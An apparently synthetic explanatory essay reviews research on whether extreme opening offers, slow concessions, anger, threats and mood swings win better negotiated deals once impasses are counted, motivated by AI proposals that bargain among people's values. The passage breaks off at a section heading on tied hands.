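# Do hardline postures win better deals? Evidence from negotiation research and diplomacy, and what it predicts for values bargained through an AI

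## What is a hardline posture, and how can one tell whether it won?

A hardline posture in a negotiation is an extreme opening demand, a pattern of few, small concessions, or a declared refusal to compromise. Some people adopt one because they sincerely hold the position, others because they expect it to win a better deal. Either way, a party that won't compromise may get more than a flexible one, since any agreement has to meet its demands, but it may also get nothing, since the other side can leave.

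The question matters for AI because some proposals for aligning a powerful AI with many people at once would have it bargain among their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a well-known related proposal, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. If hardline postures win better deals, people would have a reason to hold, or claim to hold, values they will not compromise on.

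### The terms, in one car sale

Suppose a woman is selling a used car to a private buyer, and a dealer has already offered her $2,000 for it. The dealer's offer is her outside option, which is what she gets if she walks away from the buyer. She has no reason to sell for less, so $2,000 is also her reservation value, the worst terms she would accept. The buyer can get an equivalent car across town for $7,000, so he will pay up to that much for hers. Any price between $2,000 and $7,000 leaves both better off than no deal, and that range is the bargaining zone.

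*The price is right*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, points out that a party can also set its reservation value arbitrarily instead of basing it on its outside options. The seller might refuse anything under $4,000 because she once told her brother the car was worth that much.

If the two sides end a negotiation without a deal, they have reached an impasse. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, warn against treating every impasse as a mistake. They asked people about their most recent negotiation that ended without agreement. In 17% of cases both sides wanted the impasse, in 39% one side forced it on the other, and in 44% neither side wanted it.

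The default outcome is what happens to everyone if there is no agreement. In the car sale, each party takes their outside option, so she sells to the dealer and he buys across town. The distinction between default outcomes and outside options matters when the parties cannot leave each other. If two brothers inherit the car jointly and cannot agree what to do with it, neither has an outside option. The car sits in a garage losing value, and the brother who minds that less has the stronger bargaining position.

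Haggling over price alone is distributive negotiation, because each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called this the "distributional" side of bargaining and separated it from the "efficiency" side, the search for adjustments that profit both parties. Negotiation that offers such adjustments is now called integrative, and it needs several issues that the parties rank differently. Say the seller has a set of winter tyres she no longer needs and badly wants her money by Friday, while the buyer needs tyres and has the cash ready. Both gain if she includes the tyres in exchange for payment by Friday. She will miss that trade if she refuses to discuss anything except her price.

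### Four things that go by the name

Researchers and diplomats use "hardline" for several kinds of behaviour, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the rest.

The seller might open with an extreme demand, asking $9,000 for a car that nobody would value above $7,000. She might instead open at an ordinary price and concede slowly, coming down $50 each time the buyer goes up $200. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, describe slow conceding as making concessions that are small, rare, delayed or a mix of these. Negotiators often combine the two tactics, and In-Mind's description of a "hard line" includes both, but a negotiator can use either without the other.

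A threat adds a penalty for refusing. Schelling distinguished threats to do something a party would not want to do from announcements of what it would do anyway. A seller who says she will sell her car to the dealer unless the buyer offers more than $2,000 is only announcing what she would do anyway. If she says she will push the car into the river unless she gets $6,500, she is threatening an act that would hurt her too, so the buyer has to decide whether to believe her.

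Finally, she may say that she cannot compromise, because she has promised her husband not to take less than $6,500, or because the car was her father's and she will not haggle over it. This may be true, and Schelling argued that being visibly unable to retreat can itself strengthen a bargainer's position. She is telling the buyer that her reservation value is higher than he thought, and he can take the price or leave without being punished.

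These postures work in different ways. An extreme demand shifts the other side's sense of what price is plausible. Slow concession tests how long the other side will keep making concessions to move the talks forward. A threat makes refusing a deal worse for the other side than walking away would otherwise be, and a claim to be unable to concede changes the other side's belief about which deals are possible.

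### What toughness has to earn

Let p be the probability that a posture ends in a deal, v the value of the deal when there is one, and d the outside option. The expected payoff of the posture is then

pv + (1 − p)d

The second term, which covers failed negotiations, is easy to forget. Schweinsberg and colleagues recommend that researchers who include failed negotiations in their averages value each one at the negotiator's outside option or reservation value, if the study's instructions give one. Of the 1,015 studies they coded, 19 counted an impasse as the outside option.

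Rearranged, the payoff is d + p(v − d). Since d comes to the party under either posture, toughness pays only if

p_hard(v_hard − d) > p_soft(v_soft − d)

In words, what counts is the margin over walking away, multiplied by the chance of getting it.

In the car example, with prices in hundreds of dollars, a moderate seller closes 90% of her deals at a price of 50, and a hard seller closes 70% of hers at 60. The table gives their expected payoffs if a dealer will pay 20 for an unsold car, and if an unsold car is worth nothing because no dealer wants it.

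| Posture | Chance of a deal | Price if there is a deal | Expected payoff, outside option 20 | Expected payoff, outside option 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| Hard | 70% | 60 | 48 | 42 |

A hard posture earns more than a moderate one if the seller's outside option is above 15, and less if it is below, so the same behaviour toward the same buyers is right for one seller and wrong for the other. The hard seller's advantage is also fragile. With the dealer's 20 as her outside option, she needs to close at least 67.5% of her deals to match the moderate seller, so a fall from 70% to 67% would turn her gain into a loss. A fall of that size is likely if buyers harden too, so p depends on both sides' behaviour.

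Mertes and colleagues measured p in an experiment. Participants played the buyer of a factory and bargained by online chat with a seller whom the experimenters controlled. The seller's outside option was 12 million euros, and the buyer's was to build a new plant for 30 million. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to sellers with different patterns of concession. When the seller matched every concession in full, 6 of 43 negotiations failed. When the seller gave back only a quarter of each concession, 30 of 44 failed. The chance of a deal was therefore about 86% with the matching seller and 32% with the stingy one, so by the rule above the stingy seller would need a margin 2.7 times as large to break even. The opening offers were 11 and 31 million, so a buyer and a matching seller would meet at about 21 million, 9 million above the seller's outside option. The stingy seller would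 then need a margin of more than 24 million, but the bargaining zone was only 18 million wide, so no price that the buyer could sensibly accept would have made up for the lost deals.

That verdict is unusually harsh, partly because of the set-up. Participants received the same 15 euros whatever happened, so they lost no money by walking out. The seller's script also stated the size of both concessions in every round, which made the stinginess obvious.

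Because the rule relies on an average, it suits a dealer who sells hundreds of cars better than a person who bargains once over something she can't do without. She may reasonably prefer a safer posture with a slightly lower expected payoff.

### Four yardsticks

Price and probability do not exhaust what a posture can win or lose, so a fair judgement needs four measures:

- the terms, when the parties reach a deal;
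- the chance that they reach one;
- the relationship and the compliance that follow;
- the effect on later bargains, with the same party or with others who were watching.

A hardline posture can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of distributive negotiation and found that hardline strategies brought better economic outcomes, while softline strategies brought better social and emotional ones. Psychologists measure social and emotional outcomes as subjective value, which is how satisfied negotiators are with the deal, the process, the relationship and their own performance. Subjective value can have financial effects later, because a party that resents a deal may delay carrying it out or go to court. Schweinsberg and colleagues note that such costs can exceed the cost of having no deal.

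A hardline posture could help or hurt in later bargains. Buyers may stop haggling with a seller known for never lowering the price, or they may take their business elsewhere. Schelling described negotiators who stand firm on a small matter because yielding would lead the other side to expect less firmness in the next negotiation. For such negotiators, even an impasse may be worthwhile.

Researchers have studied these yardsticks very unevenly. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) gathered 374 measured effects of opening offers. Of these, 320 concerned the value of the agreement, 41 concerned subjective value and 13 concerned impasses. All but 17 came from one-time encounters with no possibility of long-term effects. The literature therefore has the most evidence on the yardstick most favourable to toughness, and almost none on long-term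 effects.

### Two ways to misread the record

Many studies count only the deals that closed. In the car example, a researcher who did this would find that hard sellers got 60 and moderate ones 50, and would report a 20% advantage for toughness even if the hard sellers were losing money overall. Schweinsberg and colleagues found that 58% of the studies they coded did not mention impasses in their results, and that another 98 studies left them out of the analysis. Petrowsky and colleagues warn that this practice may inflate the apparent benefit of a first offer, because an agreement's value can be measured only when there is an agreement.

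Impasses are common outside the laboratory. In the survey by Schweinsberg and colleagues, 29% of people's most recent negotiations had ended in impasse, and they cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations in which 55% did. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) analyzed about 265,000 sequences of offers between buyers and sellers at American wholesale used-car auctions, a rare dataset that includes failed negotiations. Roughly 35% of the negotiations broke down. By Larsen's estimates, more than half of those breakdowns involved a buyer who valued the car more than the seller did, and the market lost between 12% and 23% of the available gains from trade. These results show how much money can be lost in the negotiations that other datasets omit, though Larsen did not trace the failures to hard bargaining in particular.

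Laboratory studies that do count impasses may still produce too few of them. Experimenters often pay participants only if they agree, or give them a bargaining zone so wide that it is hard not to agree. Schweinsberg and colleagues put the zone at around 5% in ordinary car purchases and at 72% to 100% in the popular factory-sale exercise that Mertes and colleagues adapted. Instructions can also reduce impasses. When Gelfand and colleagues told negotiators in a second study that their goal was to reach an agreement worth as many points as possible, and set them a minimum score, the impasse rate fell from 29% to about 1%. Under such conditions, a hard posture carries little of its usual risk of ending without a deal.

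The other error comes from comparing people who chose to be tough with people who chose not to. A good outside option makes negotiators bargain harder, as In-Mind notes, and it also gets them better results. Suppose two sellers from the table each choose sensibly. The one with a dealer's offer of 20 plays hard and earns 48, and the one with no other offer plays moderate and earns 45. Playing hard accounts for only 1 of the difference of 3, and the dealer's offer accounts for the other 2, though an observer might credit toughness with all of it. The seller with no other offer would earn 3 less by playing hard.

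Random assignment removes this problem because the experimenter decides who is tough. Petrowsky and colleagues therefore separated experiments that set the opening offer from studies that correlated the offers negotiators chose with the prices they got. Only the experiments can show that the offer caused the price.

Nobody can assign postures to governments at random, and in disputes between states the bias may even run the other way. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, the political scientist James Fearon (2002) pointed out that states choose which disputes to enter, and a government that expects firm resistance will usually not start one. The crises historians can observe therefore include a disproportionate number of challengers who saw signs of resistance and went ahead anyway, and threats against such challengers tend to fail. The most effective threats may have prevented a crisis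 altogether, leaving nothing to count. Fearon's earlier article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, applied the same reasoning to the conventional view that a state's threats are more likely to work when power and interests favour it, and concluded that the view needed substantial revision. A tally of crises can thus make toughness look worse than it is by leaving out the easiest victories, or better than it is because strong states are freer to threaten.

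## Do tough bargainers get more in laboratory negotiations?

In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide who bargains hard. Since the 1960s, psychologists have often done this by writing one side's offers in advance and having a volunteer bargain against them. The volunteer usually believes the opponent is another person.

### Do people return concessions or exploit them?

Siegel and Fouraker (1960), in *Bargaining and group decision making*, studied a market with one seller and one buyer, who had to agree on a price and a quantity. The two exchanged written offers and kept their profits in cash. In one experiment, Siegel and Fouraker promised a chance at a bonus to anyone who reached a target profit, and they set the target high for one member of each pair and low for the other. The member with the higher target usually earned more.

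*Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making* later disputed a different finding by Siegel and Fouraker, that pairs settle on the most profitable quantity even when each side knows only its own payoffs. The link between targets and results has held up better. *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner, 2020) pooled the research on negotiators' goals and found that harder goals raised individual outcomes whatever the type of negotiation.

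According to level-of-aspiration theory, which grew out of this work, bargainers use each other's offers to judge how much they can win. If a car seller opens at $9,000 and barely moves, the buyer decides he can't get a bargain, sets a less ambitious target and pays more. A seller who instead drops to $7,500 at his first objection encourages him to keep pushing for a lower price.

The psychologist Charles Osgood made nearly the opposite prediction in 1962, with the Cold War in mind. In his strategy, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, one side makes a small unprompted concession, invites the other to do the same, and concedes more if it does. People feel obliged to reciprocate, so a modest concession should prompt one in return, and a refusal to concede should make the other side more resistant too.

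The theories disagree about how people respond to concessions, which researchers can test by scripting one side's offers. Early results favoured ambitious opening demands. Petrowsky and colleagues converted many of these results into effect sizes (g), which express the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. In a 1967 experiment by Chertkoff and Conley with 240 participants, an opening offer of $2,500 instead of $2,000 improved the final price for the side that made it (g = 0.92). Yukl (1974) varied both the opening offer and the size of later concessions. The higher opening produced a much better price whether concessions were small or large, though each comparison involved only 20 people.

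Some early experiments also found that tough bargaining made agreement less likely. In one by Bateman (1980), opening at $7.00 instead of $6.70 improved the price among pairs who agreed (g = 1.49) but reduced the chance of agreement (g = −0.73).

Slow concessions are harder to judge from the early work. Mertes and colleagues found three previous experiments on whether conceding slowly causes impasses. Two reported that it did, and the third found no reliable difference. All three had 16 to 24 participants per condition, who could exchange numbers but not arguments.

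Mertes and colleagues also included two mixed conditions in their own experiment, the factory sale in which the seller either matched each concession or gave back a quarter of it. In one, the seller was stingy for three rounds and then matched for three, and in the other she matched first and was stingy later. About a third of negotiations failed in each, so the order made little difference to the failure rate, although participants rated the seller who started out stingy as more competitive. The researchers concluded that people walked away because they were getting too little, and found no sign that breaking the norm of reciprocity had a separate effect.

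The mixed conditions also allow a rough test of moderate toughness. If a buyer raises his bid by the same amount each round and the two sides meet in the sixth, the opening offers determine the price for each pattern. Combining these prices with the observed deal rates gives the seller's expected margin over her outside option of 12 million euros.

| Seller's pattern | Deals reached | Price if they meet (million euros) | Expected margin (million euros) |
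|---|---|---|---|
| Matches every concession | 37 of 43 | 21.0 | 7.7 |
| Stingy for three rounds, then matches | 29 of 43 | 23.3 | 7.6 |
| Matches for three rounds, then stingy | 30 of 43 | 23.3 | 7.9 |
| Stingy throughout | 14 of 44 | 27.0 | 4.8 |

By this estimate, being stingy part of the time earned about as much as matching, and being stingy throughout did far worse. The prices are approximate. Sellers in the mixed conditions conceded averages of 6.6 and 7.3 million, slightly less than the 7.7 million figure used in the calculation, so the mixed patterns may have done a little better than the table shows.

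### Where hardness works best

Hüffmeier and colleagues brought the two theories together in a pooled analysis of 135 effects on economic outcomes and 30 on social and emotional ones. They found that hard strategies had an economic advantage, which fits level-of-aspiration theory.

That advantage was largest when negotiators could see each other, when the opponent was male, when the instructions told negotiators to maximize their own outcome, and when negotiators knew the bargaining zone. Hüffmeier suggested in *Negotiation strategies*, a trade-press report, that it is probably easier to signal dominance across a table than by telephone or internet. Knowing the zone presumably helps because a negotiator who knows the other side's limit can make demands close to it without exceeding it. Few people outside the laboratory know that limit, and a bargainer who guesses wrong may demand more than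 the other side could accept.

Osgood's theory also got some support, because soft negotiators did best economically when they accurately reciprocated the other side's concessions. A bargainer who matches what he receives gives an opponent no reason to hold out for free concessions, which removes the main objection to softness in level-of-aspiration theory.

Hüffmeier and colleagues expected soft bargaining to do better where an impasse was likely and damaging, but it did not. One possible reason is that the prospect of a damaging impasse frightens both sides, so the target of a hard strategy has more reason to give in. Another is that many of the economic averages may leave out failed negotiations. The result counts against the idea that the risk of a damaging impasse automatically favours the soft bargainer, but it does not show that hard bargaining is safe under that risk.

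Tough language may help even when the first offer is no tougher. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* compared negotiators who wrote in a "warm and friendly" style with those who wrote in a "tough and firm" one, holding first offers constant. The tough writers got better economic outcomes. The two styles differed mainly in length and politeness.

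### What an ambitious opening gains and costs

Petrowsky and colleagues looked only at first offers but drew on much more evidence, from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. In experiments that assigned the first offer, an ambitious one increased the agreement's value to the side that made it by 1.14 standard deviations (g = 1.14). By a common conversion, 75 of every 100 negotiators would do better with the ambitious offer, compared with 50 if it made no difference.

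The effect varies widely around this average. Petrowsky and colleagues expect 80% of true effects to lie between −0.12 and 2.40, so an ambitious opening could have no effect on the price in one setting and a very large one in another. Part of the variation comes from how far apart the experimenters set the opening offers. Each extra percentage point between the high and the low opening added about 0.045 to the effect, so a demand 10% higher would add about 0.45.

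Higher opening demands cannot keep bringing better results indefinitely. Maaravi and Segal (2022), whose experiments are in the pool, tested openings from $9,000 to $21,000. In their first experiment, moving from $9,000 to $15,000 raised counteroffers far more (g = 3.83) than moving from $15,000 to $21,000 (g = 0.36). In their third, participants who faced a demand of $21,000 instead of $13,000 made higher counteroffers but were less willing to hire the person making the demand (g = −0.75).

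Across all the pooled studies, ambitious opening offers made a deal less likely (g = −0.42) and made the people who received them feel worse about the negotiation (g = −0.40). The estimate for deals is based on only seven studies.

The gain of 1.14 and the loss of 0.42 can't be compared directly, because the first is measured in standard deviations of price and the second describes the chance of a deal. A standard conversion turns an effect of −0.42 into a fall of slightly more than half in the odds of a deal. If 90% of negotiations end in a deal after a moderate opening, about 81% would after an ambitious one, and by the expected-payoff rule the margin over the outside option must grow by 11% to compensate. If only 60% end in a deal after a moderate opening, about 41% would after an ambitious one, and the margin must grow by 46%. The car seller who has a dealer's offer of $2,000 and normally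 gets $5,000 would need about $5,340 in the first case and about $6,370 in the second.

In one experiment in the pool, counting failed negotiations reversed the result. In 2012 a team led by Schweinsberg compared openings of £280 and £140. Among pairs who reached a deal, the higher opening had a huge effect on the price (g = 5.38), but it also made a deal much less likely (g = −1.09). Petrowsky and colleagues also list a result for this comparison that includes the impasses, and in that result the higher opening did worse (g = −0.50).

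### Openings when there is more to discuss

Opening offers had less effect on the value of the agreement when the negotiation covered several issues. The pooled effect was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. These figures combine all study designs, including simple correlations. Only three of the studies that assigned an ambitious opening involved several issues. The effect in those studies was 0.68, compared with 1.19 for a single issue, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on. No such comparison is possible for impasses because all 13 effects came from bargaining over one issue.

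Petrowsky and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 1,052 and 1,069 American participants. In one, participants were buying a pharmaceutical plant, negotiated only its price, and were told to pay no more than $25 million. In the other, they were buying a café and negotiated several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. The seller opened with one of four demands, from unassertive to highly assertive. For the plant, these were $21, $26, $31 and $36 million, so all but the lowest exceeded the buyer's limit.

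Each participant read the opening, estimated the chance of an impasse and rated the relationship. They then made as many as four counteroffers, and the seller rejected any that were below the original demand.

Higher opening demands drew higher counteroffers in both experiments, and buyers raised their counteroffers more by the end than at the start. Each step up the scale of demands raised the final counteroffer by about half a standard deviation in the plant sale, but by 0.38 in the café sale, which involved more issues. The drawbacks of higher demands differed much less between the two sales. Each step lowered the expected chance of a deal by 0.40 standard deviations for the plant and 0.34 for the café, and lowered the rating of the relationship by 0.43 and 0.39. Neither of these differences between the sales was statistically reliable.

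These outcomes are proxies for real ones. The final counteroffer is what a buyer was willing to propose to a seller who never made a concession, and the main measure of impasse was the buyer's own forecast. The experiments clearly show the direction of an opening's effect on people, but not how many deals a real seller would lose.

### How much of the gain survives correction

Researchers publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so an average of published studies tends to overstate the effect. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven methods for detecting this bias, some of which also estimate the effect without it.

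| Effect of the opening offer | Uncorrected g | Corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Going first instead of second, on agreement value | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Ambitious instead of moderate, on agreement value | 1.14 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Ambitious instead of moderate, on the chance of a deal | −0.42 | No bias found |
| Ambitious instead of moderate, on the recipient's subjective value | −0.40 | −0.34 |

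After correction, simply going first may give no advantage. An ambitious opening offer still seems to raise the price, but by at most half as much as originally estimated, and the method that produced the estimate of 0.56 could not rule out zero effect. The correction hardly changed the estimated drawbacks.

That contrast makes ambitious openings look worse than the headline figures do, but there are two reasons for some caution. There were so few effects on impasses that the methods had little chance of detecting bias among them. The two large experiments that Petrowsky and colleagues preregistered also found the gain, which gives it independent support.

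The evidence is narrow, and correction cannot fix that. Of the 374 effects, 366 came from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or written scenarios in which participants said what they would do. Thirteen of the 90 studies used samples from outside Western societies, and only six registered their hypotheses in advance.

### Why the price rises and the deal collapses

The usual explanation for the gain is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, illustrate it by asking whether the average temperature in San Francisco is higher or lower than 558 degrees. Even a number this absurd can raise a person's estimate of the actual temperature.

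Psychologists have two main accounts of how this works. In one, a car buyer who hears $9,000 works down from that figure but stops at the first price that seems plausible, which is still too high. In the other, the figure prompts him to look for reasons why the car might be worth $9,000, so he notices the new brakes and low mileage and overlooks the rust. A high demand may also make the seller seem powerful, as though she had other buyers waiting.

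Petrowsky and colleagues measured all of these in their experiments. When price was the only issue, perceived power accounted for 44% of the variation in final counteroffers that their measures explained, compared with 19% for insufficient adjustment and 17% for attention to the plant's merits. In the café sale, perceived power's share fell to 12%.

Some of the answers did not fit the theory. Buyers who faced higher demands said they had thought less about the plant's merits. Petrowsky and colleagues suspect that the highest demands annoyed buyers too much for them to dwell on those merits. These buyers also felt they had moved further from the seller's number. They may have been right, since a buyer who counters $36 million with $22 million has moved a long way and can still end up too high. Anchoring remains a good description of what happens to the numbers, but these experiments leave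 unclear how it works.

Anger is a better-supported explanation for the losses. Buyers' anger at the offer accounted for 42% of the explained variation in whether they expected a deal in the plant sale, and 52% in the café sale. Finding the seller unpleasant accounted for another 25% and 32%. Power mattered a lot for the counteroffer but had almost no bearing on whether buyers expected a deal. These results concern the anger that a demand provokes in its recipient, which is different from the anger that bargainers in other experiments display to win concessions.

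Mertes and colleagues saw anger develop during a negotiation. When the seller returned only a quarter of each concession the buyer made, buyers grew angrier and more convinced that she did not want an agreement. Buyers whose seller conceded little at first and then began to match their concessions calmed down over the later rounds. In both studies, the evidence that anger causes the impasse is weaker than the evidence that toughness causes anger, because the experimenters did not assign anyone to be angry. Petrowsky and colleagues also measured anger only after participants had made their counteroffers.

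If the price depends on the size of the demand and breakdown depends on resentment, a bargainer might hope to get a good price without a breakdown by explaining a high demand. But explaining it can weaken its effect on counteroffers. In an experiment by Maaravi and colleagues (2011), opening at $182,000 instead of $132,000 raised counteroffers by g = 3.11 without an argument and by g = 1.81 with one. The argument may give the other side something to dispute.

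### Haggling outside the laboratory

The largest record of ordinary haggling comes from eBay, where some sellers advertise a price and also invite offers. A buyer can pay the advertised price or propose a lower one. The seller then has 48 hours to accept, reject or counter, and the exchange can continue for up to three rounds on each side (NBER, *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*). In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) collected more than 88 million such listings, over 25 million of which involved back-and-forth bargaining.

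The journal version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that a third of these exchanges ended in immediate agreement, and most of the rest ended in disagreement or a delayed deal. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2024) found that 37% of negotiations for the median product ended in impasse.

Sellers on eBay seem more likely to insist on the price they have already asked when a buyer's counteroffer is either particularly low or particularly generous. Level-of-aspiration theory would predict the response to generous offers, since an eager buyer gives the seller a reason to wait for more. A buyer may therefore do best with an offer somewhere between the two.

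These records cannot show that a low offer causes a breakdown, because buyers choose their own offers. Someone who bids half the advertised price may be a skilled haggler, or may not want the item much and be willing to lose it.

A change to eBay's German site comes closer to an experiment. On May 23, 2016, eBay began letting desktop users attach a message to an offer, while mobile users still could not. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compared the two groups before and after the change. Among people who used the option, the breakdown rate fell by 14%. People began writing messages at once, but the benefit came later, apparently because regular users had to learn what to write. Some breakdowns must therefore have been avoidable at prices both sides could accept, and experiments in which the two sides exchange only numbers may exaggerate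 how often a hard offer ends the talks.

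## Do anger, threats and tied hands make the other side give way?

The messages on eBay helped some buyers and sellers find a price. Bargainers also use words to suggest that they will not make concessions, and psychologists have tested this by keeping the offers the same and changing only the remarks that come with them. The other side can use an angry outburst, a threat to leave or an unbreakable promise to judge the least that the bargainer would really accept.

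### Anger as a clue

In *Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004), 128 students in Amsterdam negotiated the sale of a consignment of mobile phones by computer. They bargained over the price, warranty and service contract with a buyer they believed was another student, but who was actually a program that made everyone the same series of offers. After the first, third and fifth rounds, each student saw a note in which the buyer supposedly told the experimenters what he would offer next. Some students' notes included an angry remark, such as "this offer makes me really angry", others' included a happy remark, and the rest gave only the intended offer.

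Over six rounds, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points when the buyer was angry, by 173 when he showed no emotion and by 122 when he was happy. A seller could earn at most 760 points. Van Kleef had thought that sellers might instead concede less to an angry buyer, because anger is contagious. Sellers with an angry buyer did report more anger and liked him less, but they still conceded more.

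A second experiment, with 103 students, looked for the reason. This time van Kleef also varied how much the buyer conceded in each round.

| Buyer's concessions | Points conceded to an angry buyer | Points conceded to a happy buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 208 | 166 |

The difference in the bottom row was not statistically reliable. When the buyer conceded little, sellers put an angry buyer's limit at about 9 and a happy buyer's at about 7 on a 15-point scale, where higher meant tougher. These guesses accounted for roughly two-fifths of anger's effect. Sellers apparently took anger as a sign that the buyer could not go much further, and they needed that clue less when he was conceding freely. Anger therefore helped most when the buyer was already bargaining hard, and a happy buyer who conceded just as little got very little in return.

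These experiments measured what people demanded rather than the deals they reached. In the first, sellers were still asking for an average of 462 points in the sixth round, when the buyer's offer was worth 285, and van Kleef ended the talks there. The students also had no alternative to a deal, because only those who reached an agreement could enter a lottery for the prize.

Anger seems to work less well when the other side can walk away. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) pointed out that influential studies of anger had not given negotiators the option of an impasse. When the researchers added that option, people were more likely to walk out on a counterpart who expressed anger. The earlier studies could therefore measure what anger gained when a deal was reached, but not how often it prevented one.

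### Who gives way to anger

Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, found that expressing anger helped negotiators claim more value only when the other side had poor alternatives. They argued that anger makes a person seem tough, and that toughness matters only to someone who needs the deal. The Psychologist reported that in one of their negotiations, anger worked on a job candidate who thought no other jobs were available. A car seller with a $2,000 offer from a dealer, by contrast, can ignore an angry buyer who offers less.

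The effect of anger also depends on the other side's culture and on how intense the anger is. *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations* reports experiments in which anger drew larger concessions from European Americans but smaller ones from Asian and Asian American negotiators. The researchers traced the difference to norms about whether anger is appropriate in a negotiation. Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett found that some anger won more than none but that too much backfired, according to Rice University's business school.

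What the dispute is about may matter even more. Fieke Harinck and van Kleef found in 2012 that anger helped when people were arguing about interests, such as money, but provoked retaliation and made the conflict worse when they were arguing about values.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, pooled 185 effects from 67 papers with 15,462 participants. On average, people conceded more to someone who was angry with them, but they also behaved less helpfully and saw the situation as less fair and the angry person as less competent. The sizes of these effects depended on the recipient's culture and on which side had more power.

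Conditions like these are hard to separate in studies of human negotiators, who interpret instructions differently and drift from their assigned manner when the other side reacts. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose using AI negotiators instead, since researchers can hold an agent's dominance steady while varying its counterpart's power. They note mixed evidence on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person.

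### Anger for show

Van Kleef's students read typed notes, so they had no face or voice to judge. They were also told that the buyer did not know they would see his notes, which gave them every reason to think his anger was genuine. Someone who fakes anger in person to get a better price has to look and sound convincing.

Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, compared surface acting, in which a negotiator shows anger without feeling it, with deep acting, in which the negotiator works up real anger first. Surface acting made the other side demand more than showing no emotion did, both face to face and over video, because people trusted the negotiator less. Deep acting made the other side demand less, because the negotiator seemed tough.

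The harm can also continue after the deal. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies in which feigned anger brought little advantage in the negotiation and did lasting damage to the relationship, an effect it calls "blowback". The pretended anger provoked real anger and reduced trust on both sides, which is serious if the parties still have to carry out the agreement or expect to deal with each other again.

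Anger can also trouble the person who uses it. In *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust*, Campagna, Mislin and Bottom report five studies in which negotiators who had used anger as a tactic felt guiltier afterwards and less trusted by the other side. Sinaceur and Tiedens had already advised keeping anger for short, one-off negotiations, which would include buying a car from a seller you will never see again but not most dealings between business partners, neighbours or governments.

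### Threats without the temper

People may give way to anger because they hear a threat in it. *Hot or cold* (Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, participants conceded more to an angry counterpart than to a neutral one, and the difference depended on how threatening they found the angry statements.

If so, an open threat might do better than anger. In the second experiment, participants played the seller and haggled for six rounds with a buyer that was again a computer program. Some received angry messages such as "I am very angry with your offer", and others received threats such as "Take it or leave it". Krakovsky (2012), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that when the messages came late in the negotiation, anger drew slightly more than 14 of a possible 16 concessions and threats drew about 15.5. Because anger had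 already drawn most of the possible concessions, there was little room for threats to show a larger advantage.

Angry and threatening messages both worked less well when they came early. Margaret Neale, one of the researchers, explained that an early threat looks like posturing. She said calm threats work better than angry ones because people say things in anger that they don't mean, so an angry person's threat is easy to discount, whereas someone who seems poised probably intends to follow through. Participants also found the threatening negotiators more likable than the angry ones.

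In the third experiment, the recipients had an attractive alternative to a deal, and threats still drew larger concessions than anger did. That result doesn't show that someone with a good alternative will concede much to either.

The buyer in the second experiment was a program with nothing at stake, so it never had to carry out a threat. Suppose a real buyer would pay $7,000 for a car but says "take it or leave it" at $5,000. If the seller refuses, the buyer must either lose a car he wanted or come back with a better offer and be known as a bluffer. The experiments measured how people respond to a threat when it is made, but not these later consequences for the person who made it.

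### Mood swings

Poise makes a threat believable, but erratic behaviour can also win concessions. *Crazy Like A Fox*, from Rice Business, describes three experiments that Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues published in 2013. In the first, pairs of business students negotiated face to face over a joint venture. One student in each pair followed a script with fixed proposals on issues such as profit sharing. That student either stayed angry throughout or alternated between anger and happiness. The other student conceded more when the scripted negotiator alternated.

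The second experiment used messages from a simulated opponent. After several changes of mood, an opponent who ended angry did better than one who ended happy. The third tested whether people would dismiss someone whose mood kept changing as unstable or unserious, but they took each emotion at face value.

Sinaceur and colleagues attribute the effect to a loss of control. A seller knows what will upset a steadily angry buyer. If the buyer is happy with one offer and angry at the next, she can't tell what would end the talks, so she concedes to be safe.

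The first experiment compared people with mood swings to angry people, not calm ones, so it does not show that mood swings work better than staying calm. The studies also did not compare mood swings, which leave the other side guessing, with calm threats, which tell it exactly what will happen. The researchers expected mood swings to work better in short dealings than in long ones, and to have little effect on someone with a good offer elsewhere.

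Harvard's Program on Negotiation adds in *Emotion in Negotiations* that it is still unclear whether faking unpredictability would help or harm a negotiator. The negotiators in the first experiment followed a script, so the display can work without being spontaneous, but the findings on feigned anger are a reason for caution. The madman theory, the claim that national leaders can benefit from seeming irrational, needs its own evidence because leaders deal with the same counterparts for years.

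### Tied hands

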